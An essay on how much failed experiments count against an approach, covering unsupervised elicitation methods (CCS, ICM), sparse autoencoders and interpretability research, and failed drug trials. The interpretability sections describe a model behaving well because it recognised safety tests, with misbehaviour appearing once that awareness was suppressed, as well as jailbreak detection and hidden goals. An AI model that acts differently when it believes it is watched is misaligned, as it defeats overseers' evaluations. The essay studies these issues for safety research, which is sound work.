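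The repair worked when the distraction divided the questions into visible groups. It did not reduce sensitivity to the prompt, and Laurito and colleagues said it could not distinguish a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge. A later team found that the repair did not appreciably help with mathematics problems when the prompt mentioned a professor's opinion.

### Replacing the loss and the probe

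Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, made a bigger change. Their team included Collin Burns, and they presented their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), as an answer to the criticism of CCS. ICM has no probe. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels for a whole collection of examples, and gives each set the score

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

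Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets its weight. The labels should be easy to predict from one another if they all follow a concept the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness. The penalty for contradictions stops ICM from giving everything the same label.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions this causes. ICM keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway to help it escape a bad start, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

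| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Rejecting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, the assistant matched a version that used high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. Anyone who had dismissed all unsupervised methods because of CCS would not have expected this result.

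*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, gives reasons for more caution. Simple methods came close to ICM on several tasks. One of these methods was bootstrapping, in which a model labels some examples and then sees its own labels in the next prompt. The team also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, although Wen's team had confirmed that the settings were right.

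The TruthfulQA result may also be too high. The consistency rule used there reveals which answers to a question are either all true or all false. A model that recognises one obviously false answer can therefore get the others right without knowing anything about them.

Even with these problems, ICM is well ahead of CCS on mathematics, but high accuracy there does not answer the main criticism. Wen and colleagues built one task on which they expected ICM to fail. In each pair of poems, the one that mentioned the sun counted as better, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance because it can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. No unsupervised method could have guessed this preference. The case where the desired concept is available to the model but another is more prominent is more worrying.

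ICM may be more similar to CCS than it seems. Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe based on mutual predictability, and it performed about as well as CCS. They explain that in a probe, mutual predictability amounts to separating two groups of examples by as wide a margin as possible, which CCS's confidence term also does.

The theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) is relevant to the critics' request for a better-justified loss. It relates ICM, bootstrapping and debate to a single goal, coherence, which is the probability a model assigns to its answers taken together. It argues that preferring coherent answers protects against overfitting, or learning accidental details of the examples. This is a better reason to expect accurate answers than CCS had, but it does not show that the answers come from the model's own knowledge, since a widespread misconception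 can also be coherent.

### The 2026 stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the wider verdict more directly. They compared CCS, PCA, bootstrapping and several other methods on data that lacked the convenient features of the usual benchmarks. Some were easy-to-hard methods, which learn from correct answers to easy questions and are then applied to harder ones.

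The first set of tests made something other than truth prominent. When a professor in the prompt endorsed one of two solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points on mathematics problems. Extra punctuation usually reduced scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the professor's opinion had the largest effect because it was the most prominent to the model. This range of effects supports the prominence explanation better than the "Banana" result alone.

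The same thing happened with distractions that occurred naturally in the data. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could tell if statements by politicians and others were factually correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Only combinations of many PCA probes avoided this, and they did not solve a similar problem with offensive comments.

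They also tested unbalanced data, because someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples. CCS's normalisation should make it perform worse on such data. If every answer in the training data is correct, all the "Yes" texts are true, and subtracting their average removes the signal for truth along with the signal for the word "Yes". CCS did get worse on mathematics when all the training solutions were correct. But it did as well as usual or better when they were all wrong, which the same reasoning does not explain.

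The team measured how well each method's ranking separated malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. A probe trained only to compare the sizes of numbers scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

The last test mixed mathematics with questions of political opinion that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would assign high confidence to its answers on the mathematics and low confidence to those on the opinions, but the methods assigned about equal confidence to both. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

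No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several probes, or adding some correct answers to easy questions, helped only sometimes. But the team did not test more sophisticated kinds of consistency or methods that fine-tune the model, such as the full form of ICM. Some of their data was also artificial, particularly the mixture of mathematics and politics.

### How far the failure reaches

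The failure of CCS supports a general rule that one method's failure is evidence against other methods only if they share the mechanism that caused it. It has at least three possible causes, and each is shared by a different set of methods.

| Cause | Evidence | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| The loss accepts any yes-no feature | A proof | Those that use the CCS loss |
| The search favours the most prominent feature | Controlled experiments on several models and methods | CCS, PCA, k-means, bootstrapping and probably ICM |
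| Consistency does not separate a model's own knowledge from beliefs it simulates | An argument, with some suggestive experiments | Every method that relies only on consistency, if the argument is right |

The proof is the strongest evidence, but it applies to the fewest methods. It does not cover ICM, which does not use the contrast-consistent search loss. That does not make ICM safe, because ICM still depends on which concepts are salient.

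The critics' 95% confidence that CCS would not be helpful looks justified. Given the stress tests, their 70% for the approach behind it also looks reasonable, perhaps slightly low, for finding knowledge that people cannot check. But the 70% was too pessimistic if "helpful" includes reducing the need for human labels when training an assistant, which ICM has already done.

By this rule, a failure can also count against methods outside the approach where it was found. Easy-to-hard methods use correct answers, so they are not unsupervised. They still followed political leaning when Canavan and colleagues asked about facts, probably because they too picked up the more prominent feature. An unsupervised method that could recognise how a model marks its own beliefs would belong to the same approach as CCS, but the failures of CCS would be little evidence against it.

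## Adding up several failures: sparse autoencoders and interpretability

Critics of CCS had a proof, but nobody has one against sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a model's activations as a list of features. The case against SAEs rests on a series of disappointing results, and the researchers involved disagreed about whether these counted against SAEs or against interpretability as a whole.

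### A test on harmful requests

SAEs are hard to judge because nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare them with. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore looked for a practical task, reasoning that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as ambitious as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some easier thing possible. They chose to test SAEs on harmful requests to a chatbot, some hidden inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

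The 4,046 training examples mixed harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful requests used a jailbreak, and some of the harmless ones looked harmful because they asked only how many words a harmful text contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that did not appear in training.

A linear probe weighs thousands of activations at once, so it can easily fit accidental patterns in its training data. Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that SAEs would have features for them. A probe limited to a few SAE features should use those concepts rather than the accidental patterns. They expected this probe to do no better than a linear probe on familiar prompts, but possibly better on unfamiliar ones.

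Instead, the SAE probes did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the linear probe scored about 0.999 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples, which took about 20 features.

They then checked one of their auxiliary assumptions. The SAEs were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the chatbot's own replies, so they might have missed features that matter in conversation. Further training on real chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chats did about as well, and several other variations made no clear difference. The missing chat data therefore explains only part of the failure.

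Smith and colleagues had several explanations for the rest. Harmful intent might not be a simple function of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. The SAEs might have learned imprecise versions of the right concepts, or missed some of them. They might also represent accidental patterns as neatly as real ones, so a probe would be just as likely to rely on the accidental ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true.

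One of their measurements supports the idea that the SAEs were missing something. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, instead of on the activations themselves, performed only 0.002 worse on familiar test prompts but 0.048 worse on unfamiliar ones, and 0.039 worse after the extra training on chats. The SAEs were discarding information that mattered mostly on unfamiliar prompts.

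SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. A feature that responded to question marks separated the two classes well because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

### The same question on 113 datasets

One task could have been a bad choice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets, with questions ranging from whether a headline made the front page to whether one sentence follows from another. They tested whether adding SAE probes would help somebody who already had five ordinary kinds of probe. For each dataset, they picked the probe that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two choices on fresh test data.

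With plenty of training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better in difficult conditions, so they also tried very few examples, imbalanced classes, wrong labels and unfamiliar prompts. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

One of the failures traces to a single feature. It detected mentions of a living room almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French prompts. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. The sparse autoencoder had apparently learned an English expression rather than the concept of a living room.

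Kantamneni and colleagues tried to work out why an earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Their own SAE probes, which read the activations at the last word of a text, beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When they let the SAE probes use every word, as Anthropic had, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the baselines a good way of using every word too, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on weaker baselines.

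Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. This is slight evidence that the problems won't go away soon, though fourteen months is a short time. They did not consider their work a "wholesale critique" of SAEs, and conceded that even a list of the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

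### What Marks and Nanda disagreed about

Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving SAE research a lower priority, and an argument followed on X. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both studies, said people had hoped SAEs would find features nobody had thought to look for, represent concepts crisply, and break a model's activations down completely into such concepts. He thought the first hope was still promising and said the experiments had tested the other two.

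Marks denied that the experiments had really tested SAEs, since even a perfect SAE might not have won. He thought they had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. The failure of that claim about classifiers shows a limit of interpretability in general. He added that there had never been a very strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task, and complained that his colleagues were choosing their tasks badly.

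Nanda answered that the probing result was only one of his reasons. Several other practical tests had failed, SAEs had a growing list of known defects, and most of the successes seemed niche or contrived. Developers also need to detect harmful intent. He would have been happy with an SAE probe that came close to the linear one, but a big gap meant that SAEs had not found the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck".

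Marks agreed that much of this was evidence, but wanted to sort it by what it was evidence against.

| Result | Example | What it mainly counts against, according to Marks |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs fall short on their own terms | They reconstruct activations poorly | SAEs |
| Another interpretability technique does as well | Linear probes also reveal flaws in a dataset | SAEs |
| A new baseline from outside interpretability does as well | Searching the training data by meaning helps uncover a model's hidden goal | Interpretability |
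| An obvious baseline from outside interpretability wins | A linear probe detects harmful requests | Interpretability |

Linear probes appear on both sides of this table. Marks counts a probe as interpretability when researchers study what it has picked up, but as an ordinary classifier when they only use its outputs, even though it reads the model's activations. Somebody who counted every probe as an interpretability technique would move the harmful-request result from the last row to the second, where it would count against SAEs. So part of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretability.

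Arthur Conmy, another of the DeepMind researchers, agreed with most of what Marks said and had become less optimistic about interpretability generally. He still thought SAEs had produced too little for the effort people had put into them.

Marks then described the kind of test he would consider fair. Suppose a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies relies partly on gender. A researcher can read the SAE features it uses and switch off the ones about gender, without data that separates gender from profession. Few other methods can do that. Marks and others had done this successfully, but it later turned out that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. He admitted that this made him less confident about harder cases, but he still thought interpretability could have an advantage on this kind of problem.

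### What each argument needs

Marks's first point is largely right, and it weakens the evidence a lot. Suppose a sound method would have only a 30% chance of passing a test like this even if the auxiliary assumptions held, and an unsound one would have a 10% chance. If we are 60% confident in those assumptions, one failure lowers a 50% belief in the method to 46%, and three unrelated failures lower it to 39%. Smith and colleagues conceded some of this, saying they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. The linear probe's score of 0.999 also left almost no room for improvement.

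But his objection does not cover everything they measured. A perfect SAE would reproduce the activations exactly, so a linear probe trained on the reconstruction would do as well as one trained on the originals. The real SAEs failed this easier test, with a loss of 0.048. In his own table, Marks attributes poor reconstruction to SAEs, not to interpretability.

Bushnaq (2024) had already made this complaint in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, which estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes a language model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do reliably, but agreed that the problem seemed real. All this is good evidence against the SAEs that existed at the time, but it doesn't rule out that someone could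 build a better one.

Marks's second point, that losing to an outside baseline counts against interpretability as a whole, needs more support than he gave it. It holds only if other interpretability methods would probably lose too and if understanding the model should help with the task. Marks doubted the second condition, so by his own reasoning the harmful-request result should hardly change anyone's opinion of the field. Repeated losses on tasks that supporters had picked in advance would be much more damaging.

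Nanda's argument depends on the whole pattern of results. Smith and colleagues say no single negative result was a strong reason to change their minds, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs. But they argue that if SAEs were a big step forward for interpretability, it should have been easier to find tasks where they beat the baselines. This is a good argument against the ambitious claim that SAEs would transform the field, since if it were true, SAEs should have succeeded on many kinds of tasks. It gives little reason to doubt the modest claim that SAEs are useful for exploring a model or a dataset, which is where most of their successes were.

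The argument also assumes that people had searched properly. Kantamneni and colleagues listed three earlier studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, each looking at a single example, and only two in which they had not. This is a thin record, but researchers usually prefer to publish successes, so the shortage of successes is more informative than the shortage of failures.

### How much three failures prove

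The invented team was 60% confident in its auxiliary assumptions and 50% confident in the approach. Its experiment had a 90% chance of success if the approach was sound and the assumptions held, and a 10% chance otherwise. When the experiment failed, the team's confidence in the approach fell to 32%. Suppose two more experiments fail.

If the three experiments rest on unrelated auxiliary assumptions, a sound approach fails all three with probability 0.42³, or 0.074, and an unsound approach does so with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. Confidence in the approach then falls to 0.074 / (0.074 + 0.729), or about 9%.

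Now suppose all three experiments rest on one doubtful assumption, such as the quality of the same SAEs. Either it holds every time or it fails every time, so a sound approach fails three times with probability

0.6 × 0.1³ + 0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.292

and confidence falls only to 0.292 / (0.292 + 0.729), or about 29%.

| Failures in a row | Separate auxiliaries | One shared auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
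| 2 | 18% | 29% |
| 3 | 9% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 29% |

When the experiments share an assumption, we learn almost all we can from the first one. If the approach is sound despite the failure, the assumption is probably broken, and repeating the experiment doesn't test that. We learn far more by checking the assumption. After three failures, the probability that the approach is sound is about 0.1% if the assumption holds, but returns to 50% if it is broken. Changing the set-up also helps. If two failures share an assumption and a third has its own, the probability is about 16%.

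The two big SAE studies were not very independent. Both used versions of the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, read the same layer, took their SAEs from the same public collection and tested them as probes. They also shared two authors. A supporter could reasonably have counted them in early 2025 as closer to one failure than two.

Other results weaken that defence. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with a Llama model and SAEs from a different collection. Other teams found SAEs worse than simpler methods at steering a model and at making it forget dangerous knowledge, and worse than linear probes at detecting deception. In a much older model, GPT-2 small, the raw neurons separated facts about geography better than SAE features did. These results come from different tasks, models and researchers, so the evidence as a whole belongs somewhere between the two columns.

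All these SAEs were trained to reconstruct activations from a few features. If that training objective is the problem, further tests on SAEs won't show whether a different way of decomposing activations would work.

### The verdict on the whole field

Some critics went much further than Nanda. In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that the whole attempt to explain AI systems by their internal mechanisms was misguided. They compared large models to other complex systems, such as brains and the weather, which nobody expects to reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and pointed to years of work with little practical return. Unlike a list of failures, an argument from complexity also covers methods nobody has tried. But it rules out much less than they wanted, because a model may be too complicated to describe completely and still have parts worth knowing about.

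Marks had already defended interpretability along these lines. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, even vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already, and he had never needed SAEs to be more than a fancy way of grouping activations. He accepted that people who had hoped to guarantee a model's safety by listing all its features should revise their views substantially.

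According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda came to think that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. In December 2025 his team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explaining why it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and now measured its progress on practical tasks. The team regretted having spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders, because nobody could say what a better score meant for what the autoencoders could do. The team did not claim to have refuted the ambitious programme, which it called one bet among several.

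The team's main example was an interpretability success in which SAEs did badly. Anthropic had tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, but the model was often behaving well because it recognised the tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations that corresponded to being tested, then subtracted it. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases. SAEs did not beat this simple technique. Somebody who had concluded from the failures of SAEs that interpretability does not work would have wrongly predicted failure here.

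SAEs also had some later successes. Google DeepMind credits them with helping to extract a model's hidden goal, and with revealing that models plan ahead and represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. In each case, researchers were looking for something they could not have specified beforehand. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends building a dataset for it instead.

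A different kind of autoencoder has since done better on a practical task. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The two are trained to make the rebuilt activation close to the original. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines. They could succeed even without access to the model's training data, so searching that data, the method that had impressed Marks, is not always a substitute for the tool.

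This paper, which Marks co-wrote, supports his view that a task has to suit interpretability and Nanda's view that SAEs in particular were the weak point. It also shows that decomposing activations without labels still had promise after SAEs disappointed. The descriptions may be wrong, though, because training doesn't directly reward faithfulness. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh warns that such a tool can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rightly checked their case studies with other methods, but someone monitoring a model all day can't do that for every description.

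Alternatively, SAEs may have been solving a problem that hardly exists. Researchers turned to them because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts together, and people must untangle them before they can interpret anything. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that this was mostly a mistake. He had helped collect the original evidence and now thinks he misread it.

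He modernized the design of an old image-recognition network and retrained it at the same size on the same data. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the units he counted had one main function. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model, by its most generous measure.

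If Cammarata is right, researchers gave up on reading neurons directly because their tools and models were poor, and moved to SAEs for a bad reason. The failures of SAEs would then say little about interpretability as a whole. He calls his claim a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. SAE features also looked readable to people before anyone compared them with a linear probe, so neurons should have to pass the same kind of test.

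Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that the team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He attributes the shift partly to growing demand for such work, because models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating and newer ones do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

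If an interpretability method loses to a baseline that reads what a model writes, the result could reverse as models write down less of their reasoning. That change gives no reason to expect SAEs to overtake the linear probe that beat them, because the probe reads activations directly.

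## Failed drugs and wrong targets as a model for the judgement

Marks and Nanda could not agree on whether the failures of SAEs counted against SAEs or against interpretability as a whole. Drug developers face a similar question whenever a trial fails, and they try to answer it by judging the compound and the target separately. The compound is the molecule that a company tests. The target is what the molecule acts on in the body, usually a protein, and developers choose it because they expect that changing it will change the disease. A failed trial always counts against the compound, but it counts against the target only if the compound changed the target and the patients still did no better.

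*Mechanism-Matched Pharmacology of Resistance in EGFR-Mutant NSCLC*, a review of lung-cancer drugs, applies this rule strictly. It grades the evidence for each target and separately assesses whether a drug reaches a high enough concentration, binds where it should and has an acceptable safety margin. A drug that fails those checks does not lower its target's grade.

### Three pillars and five Rs

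Between 2005 and 2009, 44 of Pfizer's drug programmes reached a decision point in Phase II, the stage at which developers usually get their first good evidence of whether a drug helps patients. Pfizer later reviewed them all, as *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics* recounts. Most of the failures came from a lack of efficacy. But in 43% of cases, according to *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had adequately tested the drug's mechanism, so Pfizer learned little about the targets from those trials.

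The reviewers concluded that a drug's chances depend on what they called the three pillars of survival:

- enough of the drug reaches the place where it should act, and stays there long enough;
- the drug binds to its target there;
- the binding has the expected effect on how the target works.

Each pillar depends on the one before it. A trial of a drug that never reaches the brain gives no information about the proteins there. The company Bionomics tested the drug BNC210 against post-traumatic stress disorder. According to *Rodent models of post-traumatic stress disorder*, it showed no significant benefit over a placebo because patients absorbed too little of it. Bionomics then made a tablet that the body absorbs better, and in 2023 a second trial found a modest improvement in symptoms.

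AstraZeneca, whose research productivity had been below the industry average, adopted a longer checklist in 2011. *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* calls it the 5R framework: the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. The share of new compounds that got through Phase III, the last stage of testing before approval, rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, according to The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018).

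The cause of the rise is hard to identify. AstraZeneca changed how it validated targets, modelled doses, chose patients and assessed safety in the same years, and *Six decades of evidence* points out that the figures therefore cannot isolate the effect of any one change. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) objected that the projects also concerned well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug. The checklist may be much less useful where the biology is new.

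There is better evidence about how to choose a target. Some people are born with gene variants that make a protein more or less active, much as a drug would. If they get the disease more or less often than other people, that supports the target without depending on any compound. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drug mechanisms with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it.

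### Four drugs against one protein

People with high levels of HDL cholesterol, often called good cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, while people with high LDL cholesterol have more. The protein CETP moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL particles. Drugs that block it, called CETP inhibitors, raise HDL, and most also lower LDL. Four companies each tested a CETP inhibitor in a very large trial. The last column shows the risk of a major cardiovascular event compared with placebo and its 95% interval, where 1 means no difference. The trials defined these events slightly differently.

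| Drug | Trial and patients | HDL | LDL | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib (Pfizer) | ILLUMINATE, 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib (Roche) | dal-OUTCOMES, 15,871 | +31 to 40% | Little change | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
| Evacetrapib (Lilly) | ACCELERATE, 12,092 | +133% | −31% | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Anacetrapib (Merck) | REVEAL, 30,449 | +104% | −18% (all non-HDL) | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |

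Pfizer stopped the torcetrapib trial in December 2006, after 93 patients on the drug and 59 on placebo had died. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, but it also raised blood pressure and aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body hold on to salt, so the deaths alone could not show that blocking CETP is dangerous. In *Torcetrapib-induced blood pressure elevation is independent of CETP inhibition*, Forrest, Bloomfield and colleagues (2008) gave the drug to ordinary mice, which have no CETP, and their blood pressure still rose. Anacetrapib, another CETP inhibitor, did not have this effect.

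So torcetrapib was doing something besides blocking CETP, which drug developers call an off-target effect. The experiment could have come out the other way, so it was the sort of separate test that Mayo demands of anyone who blames an auxiliary assumption. ILLUMINATE was a sufficient reason to abandon torcetrapib, but it was very weak evidence about whether blocking CETP helps, since the off-target harm could have hidden a benefit.

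Dalcetrapib had almost no effect on blood pressure. It raised HDL by about a third, barely changed LDL, and did not prevent heart attacks or strokes, so Roche stopped developing it in 2012. This was a fairly clean test of whether raising HDL protects the heart, and the result was evidence against the idea. Supporters could still say that dalcetrapib was too weak. Evacetrapib then more than doubled HDL and did not help either, and Lilly stopped its trial in 2015.

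By then there was also genetic evidence against HDL as a drug target. Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, found that people with a gene variant that raises HDL without much effect on other blood fats had no fewer heart attacks. Low HDL appears to accompany the causes of heart disease more than it causes the disease.

A later analysis of dal-OUTCOMES suggested that dalcetrapib had cut events by 39% in patients with one version of the ADCY9 gene. That result could easily have been chance, so a new sponsor ran a trial in 6,147 patients who all had that version. Events were 12% less frequent on dalcetrapib, a difference that could also be chance (p = 0.12). The sponsor was right to run the trial, even though most of the original effect disappeared.

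Someone who dismissed CETP inhibitors in 2015 had good reasons but was partly wrong. In 2017 REVEAL, which was more than twice as large as the evacetrapib trial and followed patients for about twice as long, found 9% fewer major coronary events with anacetrapib. The fall in non-HDL cholesterol would predict roughly that reduction, leaving no benefit to attribute to HDL. The evacetrapib trial had not ruled out a benefit of this size, because its confidence interval extended down to 0.91, which corresponds to a 9% reduction. Merck still decided not to apply for approval of anacetrapib.

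People had been using "the target" for two different claims: that blocking CETP prevents heart attacks by raising HDL, and that blocking it prevents heart attacks by any mechanism. The trials largely refuted the HDL claim. Blocking CETP seems to help slightly, apparently because it lowers LDL and similar particles.

NewAmsterdam Pharma developed a newer CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, mainly to lower LDL. In its BROADWAY trial of 2,530 patients, published in 2025, LDL fell by about 33 percentage points more on the drug than on placebo after 12 weeks. Major cardiovascular events were 21% less frequent on the drug over a year, but too few occurred to rule out chance. *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL* (Buzby, 2025) reports that the cardiologist Erin Michos has argued that CETP inhibitors could help high-risk patients who cannot get their LDL low enough.

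The European Commission approved obicetrapib for high cholesterol in September 2026. The case for the drug so far is based on its effect on LDL cholesterol. The Commission still requires the final results of PREVAIL, a trial of whether the drug prevents heart attacks and strokes, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026).

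### A drug that did its job without helping

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a fatty particle in the blood whose level is largely genetic. People with the highest levels are two to four times as likely to have a heart attack as those with the lowest. Novartis tested pelacarsen, a drug that reduces how much Lp(a) the body makes, in more than 8,300 people who already had cardiovascular disease. The drug lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78%, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026).

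After almost five years, 12.3% of patients on the drug had suffered a major cardiovascular event, compared with 12.1% of those on placebo, a cardiologist told SMC España in *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026). Steven Nissen, who led the trial, said "It wasn't a near miss" in CNN's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (2026). Novartis has abandoned the drug.

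This null result is unusually informative. A rough calculation from the two percentages and the size of the groups puts the true difference between 1.2 percentage points fewer events on the drug and 1.6 more. That excludes a reduction of much more than 10% under the conditions of the trial, but not one as small as anacetrapib's, which took 30,000 patients to detect.

Pelacarsen clearly changed its target, which also rules out the usual excuse for a failed drug. A hidden harm like torcetrapib's is possible but not very likely, since serious side effects were slightly less common on pelacarsen than on placebo. NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026) lists several remaining explanations. Lp(a) might only be a marker of something else. Treatment might have to start earlier, last longer, or go to people with higher Lp(a) levels or less well-controlled blood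 pressure and cholesterol.

In *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026), Kausik Ray of Imperial College London said the result had changed his view of whether lowering Lp(a) would prevent heart attacks, but not his view of whether Lp(a) causes heart disease. Almudena Castro, the cardiologist who spoke to SMC España, explained that Lp(a) could cause heart disease even if lowering it didn't prevent heart attacks, because having high Lp(a) from birth is very different from lowering it at 60, when the arteries are already damaged.

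That is a sensible distinction, but the failure should still lower Ray's confidence a little. Suppose a doctor was 90% sure that Lp(a) causes heart disease, and thought the trial had a 60% chance of success if it does and no chance if it doesn't. After the failure she should be 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.10), or about 78%, sure. Nissen says everybody expected the trial to succeed. If she had put the chance of success at 90% rather than 60% if Lp(a) causes heart disease, she should now be about 47% sure.

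### The amyloid hypothesis

People with Alzheimer's disease have plaques in the brain made of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta. The amyloid hypothesis is that a build-up of this fragment starts the disease. The genetic evidence for this is strong. Mutations that increase the fragment or its more harmful forms cause Alzheimer's in middle age, and a rare variant found in Iceland that reduces the fragment protects against the disease.

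Even so, one anti-amyloid antibody after another failed in large trials. Bapineuzumab failed in 2012 at doses its developers had kept low because the drug caused brain swelling. Solanezumab, which binds to dissolved amyloid and does not clear plaques, failed several times, including in a 2016 trial of 2,129 people with mild Alzheimer's. Its failures were evidence against removing dissolved amyloid as a treatment, but they did not show what happens when plaques are cleared. Some patients in the early trials turned out to have no plaques.

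Later antibodies did remove plaques. The table shows how far each drug lowered amyloid compared with placebo, on a scale where 100 is typical of Alzheimer's. It also shows how many points each drug took off patients' decline on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, with the 95% interval. The gantenerumab trials lasted about 27 months and the others about 18.

| Antibody and trial | Patients | Drop in amyloid | Decline avoided | Slowing |
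|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE I | 985 | 66 | 0.31 (−0.05 to 0.66) | 8% |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE II | 980 | 56 | 0.19 (−0.17 to 0.55) | 6% |
| Lecanemab, Clarity AD | 1,795 | 59 | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.67) | 27% |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 1,736 | 86 | 0.70 (0.45 to 0.95) | 29% |

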